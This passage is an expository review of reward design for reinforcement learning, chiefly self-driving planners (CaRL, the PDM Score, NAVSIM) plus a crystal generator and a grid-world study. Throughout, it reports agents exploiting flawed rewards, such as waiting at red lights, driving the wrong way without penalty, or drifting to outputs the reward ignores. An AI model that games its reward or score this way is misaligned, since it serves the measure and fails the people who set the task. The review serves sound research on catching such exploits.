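Training software can also undo the repair, because some learning algorithms clip each reward to between −1 and 1 to keep training stable. Knox warns about this in a lecture, using the example of a reward of −1,000,000 for a collision and 1 for arriving. Those values should make the car extremely careful, but after clipping, a collision subtracts 1 and arriving adds 1. The checks therefore need to use the numbers that the algorithm receives.

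### Searching for bad drives by computer

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) looked for ways to validate driving rewards and found no comprehensive framework apart from these eight checks. It considers them hard to apply by hand, because nobody can check every situation in real traffic for bad behavior that the reward encourages. That criticism is fair for the search for loopholes, but it applies less to the parked-car comparison, which takes a few lines of arithmetic and found flaws in seven of nine rewards. However, a comparison can only reveal flaws that show up in the pair of drives someone thought to compare.

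Software can do some of the searching. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes the reward as a small machine that moves between states such as "safe" and "uncomfortable", and combines it with a model of the vehicle. Designers still have to write the rules that the reward must follow, but a program called UPPAAL then looks for a run of the combined model that breaks one. One rule is that no part of the reward may increase once the situation has become unsafe. Another is that the comfort reward should fall when the car accelerates or turns at more than 80% of its maximum. When UPPAAL finds a violation, it returns the offending run, and the designers can correct the reward before training begins.

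## Checking newer driving rewards: fewer terms, gates and thresholds

Three years after the audit first appeared, most driving rewards were still sums. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, from 2024, cites 13 papers that simply add up their terms and nine that use hand-tuned weights. Five more switch between reward values depending on the situation, and one ranks its objectives in a strict order. The review's criticism that a plain sum gives safety the same weight as progress isn't quite right, because a designer who subtracts 10 for a collision has already weighted that term. Its broader criticism, that designers have no intuitive guidelines for balancing the terms and that the best balance may change with the driving situation, applies to both kinds of sum.

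Two newer designs rely less on adding terms together. CaRL, a driving agent from 2025, earns reward only for progress along the route. The PDM Score, which began as a benchmark, multiplies a weighted average of a few terms by gates. A gate is a factor that cuts the other terms to little or nothing unless the car meets a condition such as staying on the road.

### One source of reward

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, compute the reward at each step as

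r = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅ − T

RC is the percentage of the route that the car completes in that step, so a whole trip earns at most 100 points. Each p is a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks the reward while the car is breaking a minor rule:

| Condition | Factor |
|---|---|
| On the sidewalk or in an oncoming lane | 0 |
| Off the middle of the lane | Falls from 1 in the middle to 0 at the lane marking |
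| Speeding | Falls from 1 to 0 over the first 8 km/h above the limit |
| On course to collide within a second | 0.5 |
| Uncomfortable driving | Falls from 1 to 0.5 as the car exceeds more of six comfort limits |

Major infractions, such as a collision or running a red light, end the episode. The final deduction T is 1 for those two infractions and 0 for any other ending.

A factor that multiplies progress has no effect on a car that isn't moving. The factors for near-collisions and discomfort therefore continue to apply for the next 500 steps, or 50 seconds in training, so a car that brakes too hard still loses reward after it starts moving again.

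This structure puts some outcomes in the right order without careful tuning. Under the older CIRL reward, hitting a pedestrian scored higher than spending a second on an empty sidewalk. Under the CaRL reward, driving five metres on the sidewalk on a 1 km route loses half a point, while a collision loses all the reward for the remaining progress plus one more point. A collision also always loses more than a near miss, which can at most halve the reward for the remaining progress.

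Jaeger and colleagues describe their reward as specifying what to do, not how to do it. By the audit's standards, the factor for lane position is an exception. They included it because agents trained without it ignored lanes and drove unnaturally. The reward still contains many hand-chosen numbers, such as the 8 km/h and the 500 steps.

### When a summed reward taught the car to wait

Jaeger and colleagues compared their reward with that of Roach, a popular reinforcement-learning planner for CARLA. Roach's reward adds up terms for matching a desired speed, position and heading, which handwritten rules calculate at every step. They trained agents on both rewards with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and varied the mini-batch size, which is the number of simulated steps that the algorithm averages over for each update of the policy. The table gives the Driving Score, the percentage of the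 route completed with a reduction for every infraction, averaged over five training runs:

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

With the larger mini-batch, the agent trained on Roach's reward got stuck not driving at all on many routes. A car stopped in the right place gets the maximum score for position and heading, and loses reward only for its speed. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that averaging over more steps smooths the updates, which makes it harder for training to escape a mediocre policy, but they didn't test this explanation.

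Roach's reward also contained a loophole. The desired speed at a red light is 0, so a car waiting there earns the full speed reward at every step. CARLA's lights often stay red for a long time and green only briefly. Early in training, agents sometimes learned to stay put when the light turned green and wait for the next red. Many agents later stopped doing this but still slowed down as they approached a green light, presumably to improve their chances of catching a red one. CaRL's reward has no such loophole because waiting earns nothing and the total reward is finite.

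Larger mini-batches let many copies of the simulator run in parallel. Jaeger and colleagues used this to increase training from 10 million steps to 300 million, and the Driving Score rose from 31 to 64. The longer run took a week on one machine with eight GPUs. Roach scored 22 with its original settings, and a planner that imitates a rule-based expert scored 62. The expert scored 73, partly because it receives information about upcoming hazards that no real perception system would provide.

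CaRL had 30 times as much training data as Roach, so their final scores are weaker evidence about the rewards than the comparison at two mini-batch sizes. That comparison covers only one summed reward and one algorithm, however, and the summed reward did better at the usual mini-batch size.

Jaeger and colleagues got their best result on nuPlan, a simulator built from recordings of real traffic, after turning some of the reward's factors back into added terms. These were the factors for near-collisions, comfort and speeding, and they kept the same ratios as in nuPlan's official score. The team also doubled the training data. The score rose from 91.3 to 93.9 out of 100 in traffic that replays recordings, and from 90.6 to 93.1 in traffic that reacts to the car. In preliminary tests in CARLA, the summed version did worse because the agent got stuck not driving. nuPlan starts each car at the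 speed of the recorded human driver, so an agent there can't avoid driving.

### A crash against a parked car, again

*CaRL* doesn't include the audit's comparison between a car that crashes halfway and one that never leaves its parking space, but it gives enough detail for a separate calculation. Assume that the moving car breaks no minor rules. Then the returns are

crash halfway: 50 − 1 = 49

stay parked: 0

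arrive: 100

The parked car scores 0 because the episode ends after 90 seconds without movement, with no deduction. On a 1 km route, a car that crashes after covering more than ten metres scores higher than one that stays parked. By this calculation, CaRL's reward fails the comparison, like seven of the nine rewards in the audit.

Jaeger and colleagues deliberately kept the deduction small so that an agent that still crashes often wouldn't learn to stay still. The main deterrent to crashing is the progress the agent would lose, and this weakens towards the end of the trip. With ten metres of a 1 km route left, an agent that crashes loses only 2 points.

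Without discounting, waiting loses no reward, so the car should wait for any reduction in risk, however small. Training used a discount factor of 0.99 per 0.1-second step. The trained agent averaged 16.4 km/h, which on a 1 km route earns 0.046 points per step, so its discounted future progress is worth about 4.6 points. A crash then loses 5.6 points and waiting for a second loses 0.44, so waiting that long is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a crash by more than about 8 percentage points.

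On nuPlan, the deterrent disappeared altogether for cars that finished their route before the 15-second episode ended, and the agents drove aggressively. Jaeger and colleagues responded with a survival bonus, which pays up to 60 of the 100 points for getting through the episode without a major infraction. Progress pays the other 40. If the route takes the full 15 seconds, the same calculation gives 49.6 for a crash halfway, 60 for staying parked and 100 for arriving. This version passes the comparison, but its indifference point is

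(60 − 49.6) / (100 − 49.6) ≈ 0.21

so driving is better than staying parked even for a car that crashes on three trips out of four.

### A benchmark that became a reward

The PDM Score comes from *NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark for planners that work from camera images and other sensor data. A planner proposes a path for the next four seconds. A controller then steers a simulated car along the path while the other traffic repeats its recorded movements. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) gives the formula as

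PDM Score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC and DAC are the gates. NC is 0 if the car causes a collision, 0.5 if it only hits a static object, and 1 otherwise. DAC is 0 if any part of the car leaves the drivable area. The average covers progress (EP), time to collision (TTC) and comfort (C), each between 0 and 1. Progress is measured relative to what a rule-based planner could safely achieve in the same scene. The weights follow that planner's, so they are inherited, as CIRL's overlap penalties seem to have been.

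Researchers now train on this score. For example, *NoRD* (2026) uses it directly as the reward for a driving model, and *FlowR2A* (2026) builds its training rewards from it.

The score passes the comparison with a parked car because it ranks staying parked above causing a crash. A car that starts at rest and stays there when the rule-based planner would have moved gets nothing for progress and full marks on the other terms, for a score of 7/12 ≈ 0.58. A car that causes a collision with another vehicle gets 0, however far it drove first, because the gate applies to the whole score. Under CaRL's reward, an agent keeps the credit for progress it made before a crash.

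### Driving on the wrong side for free

In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) asked whether optimising the PDM Score improves driving. They looked for behaviour that the score can't detect, then checked whether it got worse in planners trained on the score.

NAVSIM's software measures whether a car drives in the correct direction, but gives this measurement a weight of zero. Zhu and colleagues took paths that follow the middle of the route and shifted them sideways by 1.75 or 3.5 metres, keeping the speed the same. They kept the cases in which the shifted car drove against the traffic but still passed both gates, made almost the same progress, and had identical marks for comfort and time to collision. This left 42 matched pairs in 37 scenes. The wrong-way cars travelled an average of 8.8 metres against the traffic, and the average difference in score was about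 0.00002.

The same 42 pairs show how much the penalty for wrong-way driving depends on how direction is scored. Wrong-way driving would lower the score by 0.157 if direction were included in the average with a weight of 2, by 0.278 with a weight of 5, and by 0.797 if direction were a gate.

A wrong-way path that scores the same as a correct one doesn't prove that training will produce wrong-way driving. For that, Zhu and colleagues compared released planners before and after optimisation. The planners in this table first learned to imitate human drivers and then trained on the PDM Score by reinforcement learning:

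| Measure | ReCogDrive-2B before | ReCogDrive-2B after | NoRD before | NoRD after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM Score | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.738 | 0.846 |
| Correct direction | 0.980 | 0.967 | 0.946 | 0.963 |
| Lane keeping | 0.860 | 0.802 | 0.813 | 0.827 |
| Heading jitter (radians) | 0.50 | 1.69 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Largest gap between planned and driven path (metres) | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

ReCogDrive-2B's score rose, but its direction compliance fell and its heading jitter, which measures how much the planned path wobbles, more than tripled. A larger version of the same planner changed in the same way. NoRD is a counterexample because its score rose by more than twice as much and most of its other measurements also improved.

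Zhu and colleagues point out that NoRD started from a lower score, so it had more room to improve at everything. It also chooses among a fixed set of movements taken from human driving, which may keep it away from strange paths, though nobody has trained a version without this restriction. Its reported progress rose by 0.091, even though it planned slightly slower and shorter drives than before. The average rose because the gates set progress to 0 in failed scenes, and the share of scenes that passed the gates grew from 81.7% to 92.3%. Progress barely changed among the scenes that passed.

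Optimisation can exploit the missing weight even without further training. TOAD, another system in the study, generates many candidate paths and repeatedly searches near the best ones. After one round of search, the actual score of the candidate with the highest predicted score had risen by 0.008, but its direction compliance had fallen from 0.94 to 0.91.

### Comfort that almost never fails

Comfort has a weight of 2 in the average, but it is scored pass or fail. The car passes if its acceleration, jerk and turning stay within fixed limits. It failed in only 410 of 291,504 evaluations (0.14%). One of the six checks can't fail, because the simulated car's sideways acceleration is always 0. The comfort term therefore adds the same amount to nearly every plan that passes the gates, so it has almost no influence on training.

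The limits are also far from normal driving. In a set of difficult scenes, human drivers and two versions of a planner called DiffusionDrive on average came only about a third of the way to the nearest limit. CaRL's comfort limits are even looser. In CARLA, they allow braking at 20 metres per second squared, about twice the acceleration due to gravity. Jaeger and colleagues set them wide so that the agent could comply, and acknowledge that the resulting driving might be uncomfortable in a real car.

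Pass-or-fail terms give many paths the same score. DiffusionDrive's second version generates 800 candidate paths per scene. In 274 of 450 difficult scenes, several candidates tied for the top score, about 147 on average. Some of the tied paths wobbled far more than others, but the score did not favor the smoother ones.

Thresholds can also hide changes in the car's own motion. The official score of Plan-R1, a planner for nuPlan, rose from 0.855 to 0.889 after reinforcement learning. Its average peak jerk along the direction of travel also rose by 18% in replayed traffic, but its pass rate for comfort hardly changed.

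Zhu and colleagues tried three graded comfort terms as a repair, without retraining the planners. DiffusionDrive's second version kept between 65% and 98% of its lead over the first, even though its paths wobble about three times as much. The graded terms still measured the car's motion after the controller had smoothed the plan. Smoothing the planned positions directly removed 70 to 74% of the wobble but changed the PDM Score by less than 0.01.

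### Gains that depend on the controller

A controller that smooths out a wobbly plan may be doing its job. It is a problem only if the planner's gains depend on it. To find out, Zhu and colleagues ran planners in a simulator that shows them new images every half second and lets them plan again. In one condition, NAVSIM's usual controller drove the car. In the other, called playback, the simulator moved the car exactly where the plan put it. Each planner drove the same 288 scenes under both conditions:

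| Planner | Controller, before | Controller, after | Playback, before | Playback, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 | 0.798 | 0.688 | 0.452 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 | 0.786 | 0.690 | 0.490 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 | 0.834 | 0.787 | 0.398 |
| NoRD | 0.462 | 0.648 | 0.516 | 0.672 |
| TOAD | 0.843 | 0.916 | 0.761 | 0.854 |

("After" means after reinforcement learning or, for TOAD, after search.) For the first three planners, optimisation raised the score with the controller and lowered it under playback. Under playback, the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road rose from 26 before reinforcement learning to 111 afterwards. With the controller, it fell from 66 to 27.

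The problem builds up as the car replans. In an earlier set of playback runs, 83% of the optimised Qwen-Drive's plans included slowing down, but half a second later a new plan usually replaced the slowdown with a higher speed. In one scene the car went from 4.9 to 17.1 metres per second in four seconds and ran off the road. When the researchers kept the first plan fixed, switching from the controller to playback changed the score by only 0.005.

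Zhu and colleagues don't claim that training deliberately selected movements that the controller would hide. The scenes were short and came from cases where another planner had failed, and the surrounding traffic didn't react to the car. Still, the reversals are large, so it is risky to treat a higher score as better driving if the car will run on different control software.

### What the extended score adds

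NAVSIM's second version replaced the PDM Score with an extended one, which *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes. Driving direction and traffic lights became gates, and lane keeping and a second comfort term joined the average:

Extended score = NC × DAC × DDC × TL × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

DDC covers driving direction, TL covers traffic lights and LK covers lane keeping. HC is the old comfort test, extended to include the car's recent past. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) explains that EC compares successive plans and penalizes sudden differences in acceleration and jerk between them.

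The full test also has a second stage, which starts the planner from new positions near where its first plan might have ended. The combined score is the product of the two stages' scores. ReCogDrive-2B's combined score was 0.278 before reinforcement learning and 0.270 after, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Its pass rate for the new comfort term in the original scenes fell from 76% to 33%. Qwen-Drive's clear gain on the old score also disappeared under the full test, but NoRD's combined score rose from 0.178 to 0.257.

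The extended score can therefore expose gains made by neglecting other behaviour, but there is less evidence about what happens when planners train on it. When TOAD searched for paths with an objective that included direction, its direction compliance rose slightly instead of falling, although that version of TOAD also differed in other ways. In *Vault*, Xing, Ke and colleagues (2026) trained a planner partly on its own paths that had earned a perfect extended score. It made more progress than the recorded human drivers (92.1 against 87.4) but did worse on the new comfort term (76.2 against 90.1). A planner can still trade comfort for progress within the score's average, where one point of progress offsets the loss of 2.5 points of comfort.

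Some of the new terms have generous thresholds. According to Zhu and colleagues' description of the software, a car gets full marks for direction if it travels less than two metres against the traffic within about one second. A car driving down the wrong side at 1.8 metres per second never reaches that limit. Lane keeping fails only after the car spends two unbroken seconds more than half a metre from the middle of the lane, so a car can drift out repeatedly without failing if it returns briefly within two seconds each time.

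The planner also loses no points for breaking a rule that the human driver broke in the same scene. This is sensible because a driver may have to cross the centre line to get around a parked truck. But as *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) describes the filter, the planner then gets full marks on that measure however badly it does. If the human strayed over the line for a few metres, a planner could stay on the wrong side for the whole four seconds.

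Even comparing scores takes care, because the scoring itself can change. When NAVSIM's developers corrected an error in the filter, Vault's score rose from 88.3 to 91.2, although its driving hadn't changed. *Latent-WAM++* (2026) notes that when the new comfort term can't be computed for a scene, it is dropped and the other terms' weights increase to compensate.

### The price inside a gate

When a gate multiplies the score by 0 for a collision, no amount of progress can make up for that collision in a single known outcome. But a planner doesn't know exactly what other drivers will do, so training maximises the average score over possible outcomes. In that average, extra progress can make up for a higher chance of collision.

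Suppose a cautious plan has full marks except for progress of 0.8. Its score is (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or about 0.917. A faster plan gets full marks unless it causes a collision, which happens with probability q, so its average score is 1 − q. The faster plan has the higher average if q is below 0.083. By this calculation, a quarter more progress over four seconds is worth nearly a one in 12 chance of a collision. The designers never wrote that number down, and it is harder to spot than a collision penalty of 10.

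Gates also give different bad outcomes the same score once that score reaches 0. If a car can avoid a pedestrian only by putting a wheel off the road, both choices score 0, so the score doesn't favor the harmless one. The extended score adds more such ties, because swerving into an oncoming lane at ordinary speed now also scores 0 unless the human driver did the same. CaRL's reward correctly ranks leaving the road above a collision, because it deducts 1 point for a collision and nothing for leaving the road. That deduction is a small hand-picked weight.

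## Revising the reward after watching the agent

Designers usually train the agent, watch what it does and revise the reward, because a reward that passes every check on paper can still lead to behavior nobody expected. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92% had used trial and error to design their latest reward. All eight driving teams that answered Knox and colleagues had also used trial and error.

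### What to record between rounds

The car on the short street earns 30 points by parking in the middle of its lane but only 15 by driving to the bay. Suppose the designers notice this and give the lane bonus only while the car is moving. After retraining, the car creeps along at about 1.7 metres per second and reaches the bay as the 60 seconds run out.

| Behaviour | Lane term | Arrival term | Return | Trip time |
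|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives at 10 metres per second | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10 seconds |
| Parks (before the patch) | 30 | 0 | 30 | Never arrives |
| Creeps (after the patch) | 30 | 10 | 40 | 60 seconds |

The return has risen from 30 to 40 and the car now always arrives, but three quarters of the reward still comes from a hint, and the journey takes six times as long as it should. Designers who logged only the return and the arrival rate would miss both problems and call the patch a success. They would also need to log the separate totals and the trip time, which isn't in the reward.

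A measure outside the reward also keeps its meaning from one round to the next. The 30 and the 40 come from different formulas, so comparing them is little help in judging the driving. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, which compares systems that automate this loop, pauses each training run at up to 20 points to record the agent's return under the reward it is training on, its return under the reward that came with the task, and a separate score for the task itself. If the return under the training reward rises while the task score falls, the agent has probably found an exploit.

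### A small task that experts got wrong

Booth and colleagues studied trial-and-error reward design in a grid world called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another, with walls in between. The agent has 200 steps, and on each one it can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. Each step brings a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and then the agent has to go back to the water to drink. The true measure of success is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry.

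A reward for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers chose each number from nine values between −1 and 1 and discarded the obviously wrong sets, which left 5,196 rewards. They trained Q-learning agents ten times on each reward and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did on the true measure. Then they changed one training setting and ranked the rewards again.

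They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which measures how often two rankings agree about which of two rewards is better. Tau is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair of rewards, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and about 0 if they are unrelated. For other learning algorithms, they used a smaller set of 107 rewards that people had written.

| What changed | Rewards | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
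| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, PPO or A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm, PPO or DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| Algorithm, A2C or DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |

A reward's success with one algorithm is almost no evidence that it will work with another. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data and fails on new data. This finding supports Knox and colleagues' suspicion that tuned rewards make comparisons between algorithms unfair.

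Some of the disagreement has other causes. A different discount factor can change which behaviour is best, so the first row partly compares two different tasks. Chance also contributes. With one reward, DDQN agents scored 232,055 and A2C agents only 107. When the researchers repeated the test 30 times, they estimated the DDQN average at between about 95,000 and 183,000. The gap shrank, as expected when an extreme case is retested, but remained large.

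They then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to solve the task, choosing their own reward, algorithm and settings. The participants tried an average of 4.1 different rewards. All the available algorithms could learn from the true measure, which gives a reward of 1 on every step without hunger and 0 otherwise, but 97% of participants added hints.

When food and water were close together, 83% of the final rewards led to the right behaviour. With food and water in opposite corners, only 47% did. One of the failures paid −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. Its author had ranked the four states from worst to best, and as a ranking this looks sensible. But suppose the food is nine steps from the water. The agent eats for about ten steps, then loses about 9 points walking to the water and gains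 at most 2.7 walking back:

10 − 9 + 2.7 = 3.7 points in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step

An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.3 on at least nine steps in ten. Even if it loses 1 on the tenth, it averages 0.17 per step, so it never goes to eat. The long trip is usually worse than this estimate, because the agent has a 61% chance of becoming thirsty again on the way back.

Most participants (83%) reasoned about how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the faulty rewards.

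They also report that 15 of 22 participants overfitted their rewards, meaning that one of the participant's earlier rewards clearly beat the submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This figure seems less solid. The required margin was 20,000 extra steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, or four per 200-step episode, and any of a participant's several earlier rewards could exceed it with any of the three algorithms. The test also discarded the settings the participant had chosen to go with the reward. The finding about invalid rewards doesn't have these problems, because the researchers computed the best behaviour directly instead of training an agent.

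### Five exploits in a crystal generator

A materials science project shows what can happen when a reward is patched over many rounds. In *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*, Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose new, stable crystals by choosing the elements, the positions of the atoms and the shape of the repeating cell. A crystal is stable if its atoms couldn't reach a lower energy by rearranging into other known crystals made of the same elements. The lowest energy those other crystals can reach is called the convex hull, and a structure's hull distance is how far its energy lies above the hull, in electronvolts (eV) per atom.

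| What the reward paid for | What the generator learned to make | The patch |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms that barely move when a simulation lets them settle | Structures that barely move but have implausible energies | Reward low energy |
| Low formation energy | Tightly bound fluorides that have more stable competitors | Reward a small hull distance |
| Small hull distance, with no limit below zero | Lithium–oxygen compounds that seem to lie far below the hull | Pay nothing extra below zero |
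| Limited hull distance, plus a geometry term | Oxygen and fluorine compounds with few known competitors | Ignore structures with fewer than 12 reference crystals near the hull |
| The same hull term, with those structures ignored | New packings of single elements | Give single elements the lowest reward |

Formation energy measures how tightly a compound binds, which is related to stability but does not guarantee it. Over 350 rounds of training, the share of structures containing fluorine rose from 14% to 91%. The median formation energy became very low, but the median structure lay 1.08 eV per atom above the hull, the worst result among the runs the researchers compared.

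The last two rows show how one safeguard created the next exploit. When few competitors are known, the hull is unreliable and almost anything looks stable. Prakash and colleagues reasoned that such a score was untrustworthy but not necessarily wrong, so the reward should abstain. Their training method generates structures in groups of 16, then makes those with above-average rewards for their group more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. When the reward abstained, the structure was left out of the average and had no effect on training.

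That seems fair, but it meant training could never make a badly charted structure less likely, while it did make an ordinary compound with a below-average reward less likely. The generator therefore drifted towards structures the reward ignored, and their share rose from 19% to 58%. Nearly all the growth came from single elements, such as magnesium atoms in a slightly different arrangement. Known magnesium isn't a discovery, but the new arrangement matched nothing in the database and lay close to magnesium's hull.

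The final reward gives every single-element structure −1. It does the same for any structure more than 0.1 eV per atom below the hull, because that much apparent stability is probably an error in the energy model. For other structures that it doesn't ignore, the formula is

r = −1 + c(stability + creativity + 1) + 0.4 × variety

The stability term ranges from −1 to 0. The creativity term ranges from 0 to 1, depending on whether the structure is new and unlike the others in the batch. The variety bonus keeps the batch from narrowing to a few elements. The factor c ranges from 0 to 1 and shrinks when a group repeats the same composition.

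The −1 and +1 stop the gate from rewarding repetition. Suppose a poor structure has a stability of −0.6 and no creativity, and repetition halves c from 1 to 0.5. Multiplying −0.6 by 0.5 would raise the reward to −0.3. The formula instead lowers it to −1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.8, before the variety bonus.

The field's standard benchmark would not have revealed the last exploit, because it counts any structure that is unique, new and within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull, including repacked magnesium. In an earlier pair of runs, before the researchers added the creativity term, the version with the single-element guard produced 962 compounds from 2,500 attempts, and the version without it produced 535. Anyone choosing by benchmark score would still have removed the guard, because the unguarded version scored 42.5% and the guarded version 39.3%. Half of the unguarded version's successes were single elements.

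Reinforcement learning with the complete reward raised the benchmark score from 13.4% to 45.5%. The successes were 1,134 compounds and four single elements. Because the reward and the benchmark share some components, part of the gain could be circular. The researchers therefore checked a sample with density functional theory, a slower quantum-mechanical calculation that no version of the reward had used. Among structures with enough known competitors, the calculation agreed with 63 of 67 claims about stability. About a quarter of the final successes lacked enough known competitors, so the calculation couldn't determine whether they were stable.

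They also checked whether the exploit had moved elsewhere. Before the final guarded runs, they decided to raise an alert if any one family of poorly studied compounds produced more than 15 successes, and the highest count was 11. This precaution takes little effort, and more projects could copy it.

A rule that one system needs may be unnecessary in another. The generator Chemeleon2 had no rule about single elements. They still made up only 1% of its successes, because the part of the model that outputs the atoms rarely produced them. When Prakash and colleagues used Chemeleon2's reward in their own generator, the share rose to 7.5%.

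### Measuring agreement with people's rankings

Each round of the loop requires training an agent, which can take days. A quicker test is to collect some trajectories, ask someone who knows the task to rank them, and check whether the reward ranks them the same way. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this into a number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

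σ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only by the reward, and Y is the number tied only by the person. The formula is a version of Kendall's tau, so its value ranges from −1 to 1. Adding a potential-based shaping reward doesn't change this value in tasks that never end, provided that the trajectories in each pair start from the same distribution of states.

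Their example uses the reward from Knox's lecture, which ranks a car that crashes on one trip in ten above a parked car. Most people would reverse those two. With a safe arrival and a certain crash as the other options, there are six pairs, and the person and the reward agree on the remaining five, so

σ = (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67

This also shows a weakness of the coefficient. It counts every pair equally, so a reward that favors crashing on one trip in ten gets a fairly good score. Adding easy pairs, such as arriving versus crashing, would raise the score without making the reward safer.

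The coefficient helped people choose between rewards. Muslimani and colleagues showed 11 practitioners pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty, along with a ranking of 12 trajectories, and asked which reward fitted the ranking. The practitioners picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the formulas, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient. A chart comparing the rankings brought this to 95%. But the ranking came from the task's true measure, so it had none of the mistakes a real expert would make, and the study didn't count the time an expert would need to produce a ranking.

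Choosing between two finished rewards is easier than writing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked another 11 practitioners to set all eight weights in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. For 15 pairs of trajectories, everyone saw the returns their weights produced and which trajectory an expert preferred. Six participants also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six participants' final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five.

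The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the groups were tiny. The group without the coefficient had five people and a standard error of 20 percentage points, which means that roughly one reward worked and four failed. Participants who saw the coefficient rated the work as less demanding, though they still changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 in the other group.

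Muslimani and colleagues then had software set the weights. The coefficient changes in jumps, which makes it hard to optimise, so they replaced it with a smooth version:

average of y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

G₁ and G₂ are the returns of two trajectories, and y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 otherwise. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and α sets how sharply it does so. In Lunar Lander, the agent landed successfully 70% of the time with the learned weights, 50% with the standard method for learning from preferences, and 100% with the game's own reward. The difference between 70% and 50% could be due to chance.

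The new method did better in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where the researchers wanted a fast driver. It set the weight on progress to 7.0, compared with 0.5 under the standard method, and the average lap fell from 277.7 seconds to 270.7. Under the standard method, pairs that the reward ranks badly wrong keep a strong influence on the weights, and here that influence cancelled out the rest of the data. With tanh, a pair's influence shrinks as the error grows. This protects the weights from mislabelled comparisons, but it could make exploits harder to catch. When a reward ranks a parked car far above one that arrives, the designer most needs to correct that ranking, but the method may learn little from the pair.

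### Learning the correction from comparisons

New weights can't repair a reward that lacks the right term. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave the written reward as it is and learn a correction to add to it:

repaired reward = written reward + g

Here g is a neural network that assigns a number to each state transition. The method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, also needs a reference policy, such as an existing system or a simple rule. In each round, an agent is trained on the current reward, and people compare its trajectories with those of the reference policy. The method then adjusts g to fit all the comparisons so far.

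Many different corrections g would fit, so the method adds two preferences. If the written reward already ranks a pair correctly, g should stay near zero on both trajectories. If the ranking is wrong, g should lower the reward of the worse trajectory rather than raise that of the better one. The second preference suits exploits, which usually involve bad behaviour that gets too much reward. The method weakens both preferences over the rounds in case they are wrong for the task.

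Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that if a round of repair leaves the trained policy unchanged, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy under the true reward. Roughly, the comparisons by then include both policies, and the repaired reward agrees with those comparisons. If the reference were truly better, the repaired reward would rank it higher too, and training wouldn't have produced the same policy again. The proof assumes that people never make mistakes, that they judge trajectories by how far each decision fell short of the best one, that the comparisons cover everything either policy might do, and that training always finds the best policy. A second theorem bounds the total loss during learning, but it applies to a variant with extra exploration that the researchers didn't test.

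They tested the method on the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks that Pan and colleagues had used, and on the grid world with the tomatoes. A program made the comparisons using the true reward, with some random errors. In each task, the repaired reward led to better behaviour than the reference policy. It also matched or beat every alternative by the end, including learning a reward entirely from comparisons and penalising departures from the reference policy. Each result averages only three runs. In the insulin task, agents trained on the repaired reward for much longer eventually got worse, so they may have found something else to exploit.

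The repair also makes the reward harder to audit on paper, because checking g means running the network on every step. A team might benefit more from using the method to find where the written reward goes wrong, then writing a new term by hand.

### Language models that write and revise rewards

Language models can now run the whole loop. In Eureka, a model reads the simulator's code and a description of the task, then writes several rewards. Software trains an agent on each, keeps the best reward, and sends the model statistics on how each term changed during training so the model can write an improved version. On a task where a robot arm presses a button, agents trained on one batch of eight rewards had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%.

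*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces the BIRD benchmark and uses it to compare six such systems under the same conditions on up to 21 simulated robot tasks. Five systems trained 40 agents in each search, while CARD trained four. REvolve, which keeps several populations of rewards and recombines them, was the strongest on three of the four groups of tasks, and the other five systems were hard to tell apart.

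The researchers also switched 30 design choices on and off, and only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the agent that scored highest under its own reward during training
- summarising the feedback before giving it to the language model
- selecting rewards by success at the task
- letting the model see the last four turns of its earlier work

Sending the model a breakdown by term was not among them. This is a reason to doubt that language models make good use of the breakdown, though it could still help a person looking for an exploit.

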